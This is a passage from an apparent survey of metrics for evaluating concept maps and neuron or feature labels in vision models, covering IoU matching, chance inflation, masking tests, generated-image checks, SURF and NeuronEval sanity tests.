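| ImageNet (objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the images without the concept got the higher score, so 50 per cent is chance level. CLIP clearly separates the classes, but within a class its score is nearly the same whether or not the concept is present. Noise in CUB's labels may explain some of this for the bird images, but it can't easily explain why the results on the other two datasets are nearly the same.

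A bottleneck model makes the same error when it learns "black wing" as a fact about crows. A CLIP-based labeller would therefore tend to mark as correct the false detections an evaluator wants to catch.

Hand-labelling a small sample shows how serious the problem is, and sometimes allows a correction. Let the labeller say yes for a share h of the concepts that are present and a share f of those that are absent. If the true share present is t, the labeller will report

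o = h·t + f·(1 − t), so t = (o − f) / (h − f).

For example, if a judge accepts 95 per cent of present concepts (h) and 40 per cent of absent ones (f), a reported 77 per cent corresponds to a true 67 per cent. When h and f are nearly equal, as CLIP's scores suggest for images of the same class, the formula divides by a number close to zero and no correction is possible.

The evaluator should estimate h and f separately for each model, since a labeller that makes the same mistakes as one model will have a higher f for that model than for the others. The sample should also include images in which a typical concept is hidden, such as a crow with its wings out of frame. If all the negative examples came from other species, CLIP would look far more reliable than it is.

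## How are concepts scored that a model found without names?

Sparse autoencoders learn features without names, often thousands of them. Before evaluators can score a map for "leg", they must decide which feature, if any, represents legs. They usually compare every feature's map with the annotation masks for a label and pair the label with a feature whose map fits. The final score depends on the search as well as the map, and a wider search finds better fits even among meaningless features.

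### Pairing features with labels

The simplest rule matches each label to the feature with the highest IoU, even if that feature is also matched to other labels. A one-to-one rule matches each feature to at most one label. *SCoCCA* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total similarity, to match directions learned from CLIP to class names. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) instead pairs the label and feature that match best, sets both aside, and repeats with the rest.

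Suppose feature 1 has an IoU of 0.50 with "leg" and 0.45 with "wing", while feature 2 has 0.40 with "leg" and 0.10 with "wing". The rules then give different scores:

| Rule | Leg | Wing | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feature for each label | Feature 1 (0.50) | Feature 1 (0.45) | 0.48 |
| One-to-one, highest total | Feature 2 (0.40) | Feature 1 (0.45) | 0.43 |
| One-to-one, best pair first | Feature 1 (0.50) | Feature 2 (0.10) | 0.30 |

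If feature 1 covers the whole bird, the top rule counts it as both a leg and a wing. One-to-one rules prevent this, but they fail when a concept is spread over several features. *SEMASIA* (2026) shows such a failure in a comparison of two vision models. Handwritten digits occupied a different number of clusters in each model, so the Hungarian algorithm had to pair a cluster of digits in one model with a cluster of natural images in the other.

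It also matters whether the same images are used for selection and scoring. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) finds its pairs and scores them on the same test data. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) ranks features on one set of images and evaluates them on another, as Net2Vec did for channels.

A label that fits a neuron on one set of images can fail on another. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) chose labels for neurons and then checked them on separately collected images. For one neuron, the label "dishcloth, paper towel" had a fit of 0.999 out of 1 on the original images. On the new images, the neuron activated strongly for 18 per cent of those showing the labelled objects and 37 per cent of the others. *A Case Study on Concept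 Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) used the same procedure on another network and confirmed the labels of 32 of 64 neurons. Both studies tested whether neurons detect a concept, not whether they locate it within an image, and some labels may have failed because the new photographs were of a different kind.

### How much luck adds

Suppose the IoUs of unrelated features with a label follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of m such features then has an expected IoU of about

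μ + z · σ,

where z is 2.5 for 100 features, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

The size of σ depends on when the evaluator picks the best feature. In a single image, an unrelated blob can easily overlap a leg by accident. An evaluator who picks the best feature again for each image benefits from such an accident every time, and averaging over the images doesn't remove it. If one feature has to serve for n images, its lucky and unlucky overlaps mostly cancel out, and σ shrinks by a factor of √n. With μ and σ both at 0.05 and 100 images, the expected scores are:

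| Unrelated features | Best feature chosen in each image | One feature for all 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.243 | 0.069 |

Real features are not independent, which reduces the inflation from picking the best match among many, but real IoUs have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, which increases it. Scoring a random dictionary of the same size by the same rule shows how much of a result is due to chance. Matching on one set of images and scoring on another also controls for chance when each concept keeps the same feature across all images. This can't work when the evaluator picks a feature for each image, because there is no fixed pair of concept and feature to test on the second set.

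### Locality, consistency and impurity

CFM, the model built by Wittenmayer and colleagues, has 8,192 features, of which about 12 are active in an average patch. They scored its maps against the outlines in PartImageNet and in COCO-Stuff, which labels both objects and materials such as sky and grass. Two of their metrics differ mainly in when they pick the best feature c for a label l:

locality = mean over labels and images of max_c IoU(c, l)

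consistency = mean over labels of max_c [mean over images of IoU(c, l)]

Locality allows a different feature to represent "leg" in each photograph, while consistency requires the same feature in all of them. The consistency formula averages only over images where the feature is active and the label is present, so a feature that is inactive in most images of legs can still score well.

The remaining metric, impurity, is the entropy of a feature's activation across the labelled regions:

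impurity = −Σ_l p_l · log p_l,

where p_l is the share of the activation that falls in region l. It is 0 when all the activation falls in one region. Because the background counts as a region, a feature that responds only to unlabelled background is perfectly pure.

CFM scored 44.3 per cent for locality on PartImageNet and 44.5 on COCO-Stuff, but only 15.3 and 13.1 for consistency. Its impurity was 0.33 and 0.54. (With natural logarithms, a feature that puts 90 per cent of its activation in one region and 10 per cent in another has an impurity of 0.33.)

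Both IoU metrics use yes-or-no maps. A feature counts as active in a patch if it exceeds a threshold estimated to reproduce the sparsity of training, so the number of active features effectively sets the cut. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025), from which Wittenmayer and colleagues adapted their metrics, also has a version of IoU weighted by the strength of the response. Their own experiments with variants of CFM show how much the sparsity matters. The scores here are for PartImageNet:

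| Variant | Locality | Consistency | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 active features per patch | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.355 |
| 12 (default) | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.338 |
| 32 | 47.5 | 14.0 | 0.328 |
| 128 | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.332 |
| Sparsity through a penalty instead of a fixed number | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.688 |

When more features are active, each image has more maps to choose from. Locality rises and consistency falls, as expected if the locality score is partly due to chance. The last variant beats the default on locality, but none of its features fits a part across images, so any one chosen to represent "leg" would give a poor map in most photographs. Locality therefore seems a weak measure of whether a model has a usable "leg" feature. Scoring a random dictionary with the same number of active features would show how much of the locality score comes from chance.

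The comparison with other methods also depends on the cutoff. On COCO-Stuff, two earlier methods whose features describe whole images, DN-CBM and MSAE, scored between 17.9 and 20.0 per cent on locality. Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which assigns values to pixels without defining when a feature is "active". This could explain some of the gap in scores.

### Matching features to annotated concepts

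Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) correct for the size of the dictionary in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Their features describe whole images, so they compare the images in which a feature is active with the images in which annotators recorded a concept, rather than scoring maps. They measure the match with F1, which has the same formula as Dice. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on bird photographs from CUB, labelled with 312 attributes, and on everyday scenes from COCO, labelled with 80 kinds of object.

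An autoencoder may split "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and another for bellies, so they allow a small group of features to represent one concept:

1. Choose the feature whose active images best fit the images with the concept, giving precision more weight than recall.
2. Remove the images it covers from the target.
3. Choose the feature that best fits the remaining images, and repeat until the group has three features or its F1 stops rising.

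Groups of features consistently scored higher than single features, but this depended on choosing each member to cover what the others missed. With groups of up to ten on COCO, one autoencoder with 2,048 features scored 0.40 this way, but 0.16 when the group was the ten best individual matches.

An untrained autoencoder's score rose steadily with the size of its dictionary on both datasets, as chance would predict. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of equal size. This may subtract too much, since random combinations of real CLIP activations still carry some information about the image. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower than fully trained ones when five features were used together to predict a label.

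Klotz and colleagues count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero. Most of their autoencoders allow 32 active features per image, so with 4,096 features the average one is active in 0.8 per cent of images. The average CUB attribute is present in about 10 per cent, which limits the F1 of such a feature to 0.14. The zero threshold therefore limits the scores of single features in large dictionaries. Dictionary size doesn't fully explain low scores, though. With 1,024 features, allowing 128 active features per image would make the average feature roughly as common as the average attribute, but scores on CUB were best at 16 or 32 and fell sharply above that.

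To check that a match was more than a correlation, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted. They then tested whether the "spotted" features switched on and the "solid" ones switched off. On CUB, one type of autoencoder matched the labels better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but its response to the edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. The edits to the bird photographs also switched features on or off that they should have left alone. This happened 21 per cent of the time in the groups matched to unedited attributes, which the researchers call low but seems fairly high for a test of selectivity.

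### Maps that break into fragments

Even a well-matched feature may produce a map with many gaps. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how autoencoders are trained. The usual objective scores each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches leaves the total unchanged. It therefore doesn't favour using the same feature for neighbouring patches of, for example, a ceiling.

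Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits the features into a smooth set and a local set. It estimates the smooth values s_i for patch i from the neighbouring patches alone, then uses the local values r_i to explain what is left. Training adds the penalty

κ · Σ_i |r_i|² + Σ_(i,j) (|s_i − s_j|² − |r_i − r_j|²),

where the second sum covers pairs of nearby patches and κ is large enough to keep the total from going below zero. Smooth values cost more when neighbours differ, and local values cost more when neighbours agree.

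The evaluation used activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. Mencattini and colleagues counted every value above zero as active and matched each ADE20K class to the feature with the best F1 over images containing that class. They divided that F1 by the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the same class, and kept only the classes that the classifier could find reliably. Images without the class don't count, so a feature matched to "ceiling" isn't penalised for also firing on roads in street scenes.

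The cut at zero again makes the score depend on how many features may be active. The table gives the normalised F1, in per cent, for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features (TopK) and for ones that use a sparsity penalty (ReLU):

| Active features per patch | TopK, ordinary | TopK, spatial | ReLU, ordinary | ReLU, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 65.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
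| 64 | 52.6 | 61.0 | 44.4 | 48.0 |
| 256 | 48.0 | 57.3 | 27.8 | 45.4 |

The spatial version leads in every row, though the size of its lead depends on the setting. The dictionaries are equally large, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead. The design was tuned on ADE20K, but it also gained 1.4 to 7.1 points on COCO-Stuff without retuning. Scores here fall as more features become active, whereas CFM's locality rises. A plausible explanation is that the matching rule requires one feature to serve for all the images of a class.

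Some holes in the map may come from the sparsity limit. If only 16 features can be active in a patch and "ceiling" is the seventeenth strongest, its value is set to zero and the map has a hole there, even though the feature responded. A threshold applied afterwards can't recover that response. Scoring the values before the limit is applied would show how many holes are in patches where the feature ranked just below the cutoff.

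With the smoother maps, the share of variation in DINOv2's activations that TopK reproduced fell from 70 to 52 per cent at 16 active features, with the largest losses in fine spatial detail. This may matter little for ceilings but a lot for small parts such as a bird's leg, which neither dataset tests. Filling in a patch from its neighbours could also improve alignment but make the map less faithful, since it may show a feature where the patch's own activation contains little of it.

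Smoothness is also a poor goal by itself. Mencattini and colleagues measured region coherence, which is how much more similar the features of two patches are when they belong to the same region than when two equally distant patches do not. In a simpler version of the model, raising the penalty from ten to a hundred times its chosen strength increased coherence by 16 points and reduced normalised F1 by 43.

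### Features that match no label

All of these matching scores average over labels, so features without a label don't affect them. If each of the 312 CUB attributes is matched to a group of at most three features, the attributes can account for no more than 936 of the 4,096 features. The remaining features, at least 3,160, might be meaningless, or the annotators might have had no word for them. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some represent low-level patterns or backgrounds that matter to the model.

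*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), a study of a language model, examined groups of words that matched no predefined label. Some combined several known labels, some had a clear meaning that no label covered, such as compound words, and some made no sense. In CFM, Wittenmayer and colleagues found features for shapes and textures that have no common name. The automatic naming step named one of them "pigs knuckles", apparently because of a similar shape.

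A label can also be too specific. Klotz and colleagues looked at the four images that most strongly activated the features matched to "orange upperparts". All four birds were orange, but three had the colour on their underparts. The features seem to represent "orange", and they score lower because CUB's annotations tie each colour to a body part.

People can judge a feature without a fixed vocabulary by describing what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. When Wittenmayer and colleagues tested about 900 CFM features this way, raters found more than half mostly or completely consistent. They included mixtures of unrelated images as controls, but excluded anyone who rated one of these above 3 out of 5. This removes careless raters, but also those most inclined to see patterns in noise, so the remaining ratings may make the features look more meaningful than they are.

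Another option is to add words to the vocabulary and test them as labels. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) labels a network's neurons from a list that goes beyond the model's original vocabulary, then checks, for instance, whether the neurons labelled "rug" respond most to the one picture of a rug among four. Success on new images is good evidence that the original vocabulary lacked a word. Failure is less informative, because the right word may still be absent from the list. A longer list makes that less likely, but it also makes a meaningless feature more likely to match a name by chance.

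## What can be measured with no location labels at all?

An evaluator with no outlines, points or boxes can still change the image and record how the model's output changes. The evaluator can also generate pictures of a named concept, try to rebuild the model's output from the explanation, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict that output. Most of these tests come closer to measuring faithfulness than a comparison with an annotation, but they give little information about whether a map for "grey leg" falls on a leg.

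### Deletion and insertion curves

If a model relies on certain pixels, hiding them should lower its score. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, describe how the deletion test applies this idea to class heatmaps:

1. Sort the heatmap's cells from the highest value to the lowest.
2. Black out the part of the image under the highest cell, run the model again, and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
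3. Do the same with the next cell, and continue until the whole image is black.
4. Divide the scores by the highest of them, plot them against the share of the image hidden, and measure the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a small area under the score curve is good because it means the score dropped sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and sharpens it cell by cell in the same order, so a large area is good in that test. For a concept map, an evaluator could record the concept's score instead of the class's.

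Both curves depend only on the order of the cells. In the ten-cell example, maps A and B give identical curves if the software breaks ties from left to right, despite B's spillover.

Gomez and colleagues also tested whether a cell's heatmap value reflects its effect on the class score, by correlating the value with the change in score when they hid or revealed the cell. Across 11 kinds of heatmap for bird photographs, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.57 for hiding cells. For revealing them, it was between −0.12 and 0.04, so a cell's value was almost unrelated to how much revealing it changed the score. This supports the earlier objection to treating heatmap values as degrees of membership.

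A more serious problem is that a half-black photograph is unlike anything in the training data. Gomez and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of masked images with those of 500 ordinary images. When 40 per cent of the image was hidden, the representations were already far from the ordinary ones. The score may therefore fall because the black patches make the image unlike the training data, not because they hide evidence. The representations of blurred images seemed to stay somewhat closer.

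*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called ROAD that fills the hidden pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. It removes pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first, and scores the gap between the two results. The filled images look more natural, but ROAD still uses only the order of the pixels.

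### Average drop, average increase and average gain

Average drop tests the whole heatmap in one step. The evaluator scales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each pixel of the image by the value there, so that regions with low values go dark. Let y be the model's probability for the class on the full image, and o its probability on the masked one. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, give two scores:

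average drop = mean of max(0, y − o) / y

average increase = share of images where o > y

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, added another:

average gain = mean of max(0, o − y) / (1 − y)

A good map has a low drop, a high increase and a high gain. If masking lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.60, the drop is 25 per cent and the gain is 0. If masking raises it from 0.80 to 0.90, the drop is 0 and the image counts towards the increase. The gain is then 50 per cent, because the probability has moved halfway from 0.80 to 1.

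Poppi and colleagues showed how easily a useless map can do well on drop and increase. Their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0, so the masked image is almost the same as the original. On the network VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15 per cent and an average increase of 45.5 per cent. Score-CAM, the best real method, had an average drop of 26.1 per cent and an average increase of 24.8 per cent. They write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores on all six networks they tried, but in their results Score-CAM had the higher increase on the two deepest networks.

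Average gain detects Fake-CAM because it measures the size of each rise in probability. Removing one corner pixel raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, but only by a tiny amount, so the gain is close to zero. The deletion test also detects it, with an area of 32.9 per cent on VGG-16 against 8.8 to 11.6 per cent for the real methods. The insertion test was less reliable, since Fake-CAM scored better than three of the five real methods on that network, even though nearly all its values are tied and the pixel order must have come from the software's tie-breaking rule.

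Gain can also mislead, because a heatmap can make the model more confident than it was on the original photograph without showing what the model used in that photograph. The Opti-CAM method, for example, produces each heatmap by maximising the class score of the masked image, which is very close to what gain measures.

Average drop also fails on less extreme maps than Fake-CAM. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a map with a value of 0.5 at every pixel but two, which halves the brightness of the image. Its average drop was comparable to that of real methods. Average drop was also the metric that agreed least with the known answers on their synthetic images.

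### Masking tests on concept maps

SL-CBM, the bottleneck model whose creators also introduced Compact IoU, is a rare case where researchers applied these scores to concept maps. Zhang and colleagues compared it with CSS and with PCBM, which adds a concept layer to a network that is already trained. The results for concept maps on RIVAL-10, in per cent, were:

| Model | IoU | Average drop | Average increase | Average gain |
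|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, ResNet | 6.2 | 0.6 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| PCBM, transformer | 4.7 | 0.6 | 65.4 | 9.7 |
| CSS | 17.1 | 7.3 | 34.3 | 10.5 |
| SL-CBM | 16.2 | 3.7 | 47.9 | 13.4 |

The transformer version of PCBM has the best average drop and increase but the worst IoU, so anyone choosing a model by drop would pick the one whose maps overlap least with the annotated concepts. SL-CBM leads only on gain, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most reliable of the three scores because it detects Fake-CAM. On CUB, where all the models use a small ResNet, SL-CBM leads on drop (4.2 per cent) and gain (10.6), and CSS leads on increase.

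The ResNet version of PCBM scores almost the same as Fake-CAM, with a tiny drop, an increase near one half and almost no gain. Its maps may leave most of the image visible, or its class probabilities may hardly respond to masking of any kind. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because each row of the table has a different model as well as different maps. Masking each model's images with a uniform map and with another image's map would show how much of the score comes from the model alone.

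It is also unclear how much these scores depend on the concept. Zhang and colleagues define a good concept map as one whose concept scores highest when the map is used to mask the image. But their drop, increase and gain scores measure changes in the class probability. A map for "horn" can therefore score well if it keeps whatever identifies the animal, whether or not that includes the horns. They also scored each model's class heatmaps, and on RIVAL-10 every score was within two percentage points of the concept maps' score. Measuring the concept's own score after masking would be a more direct test.

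Zhang and colleagues also tried using gain to choose which concepts to correct first on CUB. This helped only to a limited extent, which suggests that low gain is an unreliable sign that a particular concept has gone wrong.

### Pictures made to order

Masking asks whether a region matters. Generated images can test whether a name fits, at least for the image as a whole. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, check the label that some method has given to a neuron (in a convolutional layer, a channel). The test has three steps:

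1. Give the label to a text-to-image model, which produces a set of pictures of it.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and average the channel over its grid, as the labelling method INVERT does.
3. Compare the two sets of numbers.

They make the comparison with AUROC, and also report the difference between the two means, divided by the standard deviation of the control set.

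Output neurons provide a check, because each one's correct label is known. Across 50 such neurons in each of four networks, the correct labels had a mean AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels. Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on the second-to-last layers of six networks. Mean AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, and from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN, which writes free descriptions.

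INVERT had the highest AUROC on four of the six networks and tied on another, but it also chooses its labels by AUROC, so the test may favour it. CLIP-Dissect had the largest difference between means on five of the six. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator. MILAN's labels include "white areas" and "nothing", and it's unclear what a correct image of "nothing" would show.

CoSy's score, like INVERT's, tests the label and not the location. A channel that responds to the water around boats will pass the test for "boat", because most generated pictures of boats include water. Comparing the label with random ones is too easy a test to reveal this. A harder test would use generated pictures of boats on dry land and of water without boats.

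Generated pictures can also replace the photographs used to define a concept. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026). For each concept, they made 200 pictures with each of three generators. They then fitted one concept activation vector to the generated pictures and another to real photographs, and measured the cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

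The average similarity was 0.54 for two of the generators and 0.59 for the third. For some concepts, it depended heavily on the generator. For "cloister", it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how similar the vectors from two independent collections of real photographs would be. Astolfi and colleagues compared subsets only within one collection. Those comparisons showed that generated pictures of a concept vary less than real ones, since vectors from small generated subsets were more similar to each other than those from small real subsets.

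Their most informative test measured how far a concept's importance to the class fell when an image editor removed the concept from photographs, such as the grass from photographs of golf balls. The average fall was 0.031 with vectors from real photographs, but only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated images. The vectors from generated images seem to miss some of what the network responds to when the concept is present. This test, too, concerns whether the vector represents the concept, and nobody checked which parts of the photographs the resulting maps highlighted.

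### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

A faithful explanation should contain enough information to reproduce the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), turn this into a measure called SURF, for methods that discover concepts without labels. Such methods typically explain a class by listing concepts, how strongly each one is present in the image, and how important each one is for the class. Kumar and Ahuja combine these by the simplest possible rule, called a surrogate because it stands in for the model:

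predicted score for class i = Σ_k importance of concept k for class i × strength of concept k

Two measures compare the result with the model's actual output. One is the average error in the raw class scores. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences in the class probabilities, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

The surrogate has to be simple because it represents the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Earlier measures rebuilt the network's internal representation from the concepts, in one case with a second trained network, and passed the result through the original final layer. They did not use the importance values. When Kumar and Ahuja kept the correct concepts but randomised their importances, one earlier measure still gave a perfect score, while SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.86.

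They also reject deletion tests for concepts. Setting a concept's strength to zero inside the network may not remove the concept entirely, may disturb other concepts, and may produce an internal state that no real image would produce. The same objections apply to covering parts of an image with black patches.

They tested seven methods on a ResNet trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class:

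| Method | Same top class as the model | Probability error | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

Five of the seven surrogates usually picked the same class as the model, but their probabilities were often far off. If a model gives "nuthatch" a probability of 0.95 and the surrogate gives it 0.35, with the rest spread thinly over other classes, the top class matches but the error is about 0.6. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years.

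Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Their reading is strict, because an explanation whose class scores were all half the model's would rank every class correctly and still have a large error. But the rank correlations, which ignore scale, are also low, so scale can't account for all of the error.

A good SURF score doesn't guarantee that people can understand the explanation. MCD and HU-MCD include a leftover component that represents whatever their concepts miss, and users can't interpret it. The experiments use the network's final layer, which no longer has a spatial grid, so there is no concept map to test. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF doesn't extend to earlier layers, where most concept maps come from.

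### Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

An explanation can be faithful and still be useless to its readers. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, measure usefulness by whether a reader of the explanation can predict what the model will do. Experiments of this kind normally need many human participants, so they used language models as simulated users. The models they explained classify text, not images, but the design would carry over:

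1. The simulated user reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It sees examples with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's output on new examples with no explanation, because an explanation of the new prediction could give the answer away.

The score is the share of the simulated users' predictions that match the classifier's output, even when the classifier is wrong. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each representation by adding up parts, ranked first among the concept-finding methods. Two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. However, explanations made no clear difference when the simulated users could see the real class names. They helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0".

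*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, explains much of this. The classifier had misclassified half of the test examples, so a user who always gave the correct class would score 0.5. Yet simulated users who saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors while knowing nothing about the classifier, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

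Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The follow-up added a baseline whose only "concepts" are the class names, so the explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon". This baseline contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method because the simulated user could learn from it what the anonymous labels stood for.

The scores were also insensitive to the concepts' names. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" was a list beginning "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", while another's included "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 when the class names were visible. The original ConSim study also acknowledges that there is no proof human users would rank the methods in the same order.

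### The right region under the wrong name

The bottleneck model described earlier predicts "black wing" from a crow's head. Suppose its concept map correctly highlights the head. Hiding the head lowers the probability of "crow", so the deletion score is good. Keeping only the head preserves that probability, so the average drop is low. If the class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores, SURF's surrogate reproduces it exactly. A person who learns that "black wing" counts towards "crow" will predict the model's output well on ordinary photographs of crows, which do have black wings. Even CoSy might give the name a good score, because a picture generated for "black wing" will often include the rest of a black bird.

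These tests can show that the region or the concept matters to the model, but not that "black wing" is the right name for it. Comparing the map with an outline of the wing would expose the error, but this requires the annotation that the tests are meant to avoid. It would also give the map an IoU of 0, even though the map correctly shows what the model uses.

Domeniconi and colleagues describe a similar conflict in medicine. If every training X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, a model can learn to look for the cross. A heatmap that highlights the cross is then faithful to the model, but it doesn't overlap with the tumour, so a radiologist would probably call it a bad map.

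A heatmap can also gain IoU by highlighting pixels that don't affect the model's output. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) studies a network built so that the bottom quarter of the image cannot affect its output. All but one of the heatmap methods tested on it, which included several relatives of Grad-CAM, still highlighted that strip to some extent. If an annotated object lay there, covering it would raise these heatmaps' IoU, although blacking out the strip would not change the model's prediction.

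## How can one tell whether a metric is any good?

Metrics often rank the same maps differently, and the rankings alone can't show which metric to trust. Researchers can test the metrics on cases where they already know what a good score should look like. The most systematic attempt is *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, in which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng apply two simple tests to 18 metrics. Their tests concern whether a concept's name fits a unit, not where in the image the unit responds. A unit here is any part of a network that gives one number per input, such as a neuron, an autoencoder feature or a concept activation vector.

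### A common form for the metrics

Nearly all published ways of scoring a unit's name compare two lists of numbers. The list a holds the unit's activation on each image, and the list c holds each image's label, usually 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A metric is a function s(a, c) that gives a higher value for a better match. Network Dissection's IoU fits the same form, with one entry per pixel instead of per image.

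Oikarinen and colleagues call this framework NeuronEval and fit 19 existing methods into it. The methods differ in their metric, the source of their labels, their choice of images, and whether each entry is an image, a pixel or a word. Separating these choices allows one to change the metric while keeping everything else the same.

Their opening example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the first three, so its correct name is "pet". Three metrics score four possible names as follows:

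| Name | Recall: share of activating images that fit the name | Precision: share of images fitting the name that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out "pet". (The names "recall" and "precision" are the reverse of those in earlier sections, because the paper treats the label as a prediction of the activation.)

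In a common kind of human evaluation, people see the images that most activate a unit and say whether the name fits them. Their answers measure only recall in this sense, so raters would accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

### Removing and adding labels

The two tests turn the example into a general procedure. Each starts from a unit and its correct concept:

- The missing labels test deletes each of the concept's positive labels with a probability of one half. The result resembles a name that is too specific.
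- The extra labels test adds false positive labels at random until there are about twice as many as before. The result resembles a name that is too general.

The score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues scale every metric from 0 to 1 and count the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, six with images and two with text, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. A metric passes if, in both tests, this share exceeds 90 per cent for the real units on average and for the simulated ones.

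The table shows the results on real units for 11 of the metrics. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

| Metric | Score fell, labels missing | Score fell, labels added | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
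| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Difference between means | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1 pass. F1 always ranks two matches in the same order as IoU. INVERT names channels using "inverse AUC", which is the AUROC with the activation as the prediction and the label as the truth. This metric fails the missing labels test, so it favours names that are too specific.

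Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images and the unit activates on exactly those 10. Deleting five of the labels cuts the IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy falls only to 0.995, because the labels and activations still match on 995 images, and inverse AUC only to 0.997. For a concept in one image in a thousand, the fall in accuracy is too small to count. The same arithmetic applies to pixels, where small parts such as legs are the rare concepts.

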